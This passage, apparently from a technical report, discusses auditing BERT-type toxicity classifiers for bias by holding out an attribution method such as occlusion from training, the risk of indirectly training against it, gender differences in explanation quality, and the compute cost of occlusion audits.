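The audit suggests that a developer could train a toxicity classifier with a penalty on gradient times input, which gave Wang and colleagues a good balance between accuracy and fairness, and then check it for bias with occlusion. Occlusion was the best detector of bias in ordinary BERT and stayed reliable after training. Integrated gradients would be a poor choice for this check because they became worse at detecting bias after training with gradient-based penalties, even though they are a different method from the plain gradient.

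Holding out an attribution method as well as running swaps is useful mainly because the method can point to words that are not on the developer's list, such as a dialect word or a place name that the model has started to use instead of a group name. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues use attributions this way for image models, comparing saliency maps to see how debiasing changes what a model focuses on. They report that successful debiasing methods shift this focus systematically. Such a shift is much better evidence if the loss did not reward it.

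A held-out attribution method needs its own checks. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) tested six attribution methods on four BERT-type models and GPT-2, using pairs of sentences about men and women. Explanation quality, including faithfulness, differed significantly by gender even in models without significant bias. An audit could therefore miss unfair predictions about one group more often than about another, so the developer should compare the held-out scores with swaps separately for each group.

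The team also has to avoid training on the held-out method indirectly. If it trains 50 models with different penalty strengths and picks the one with the lowest occlusion scores, occlusion is no longer held out. The team can avoid this by using occlusion only for a final check on one chosen model, but then it cannot use occlusion to guide development.

Reserving occlusion for audits also gives up a strong training signal, since on RoBERTa, occlusion penalties reduced bias the most. The number of model runs an audit needs depends on the length of the text. Scoring every token of a 50-token comment takes 51 runs, so auditing 2,000 comments takes 102,000, which is practical for a model as small as BERT. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the developer could remove passages of 500 tokens instead of single tokens. This takes 201 runs per prompt but doesn't show which words within a passage the model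 used.
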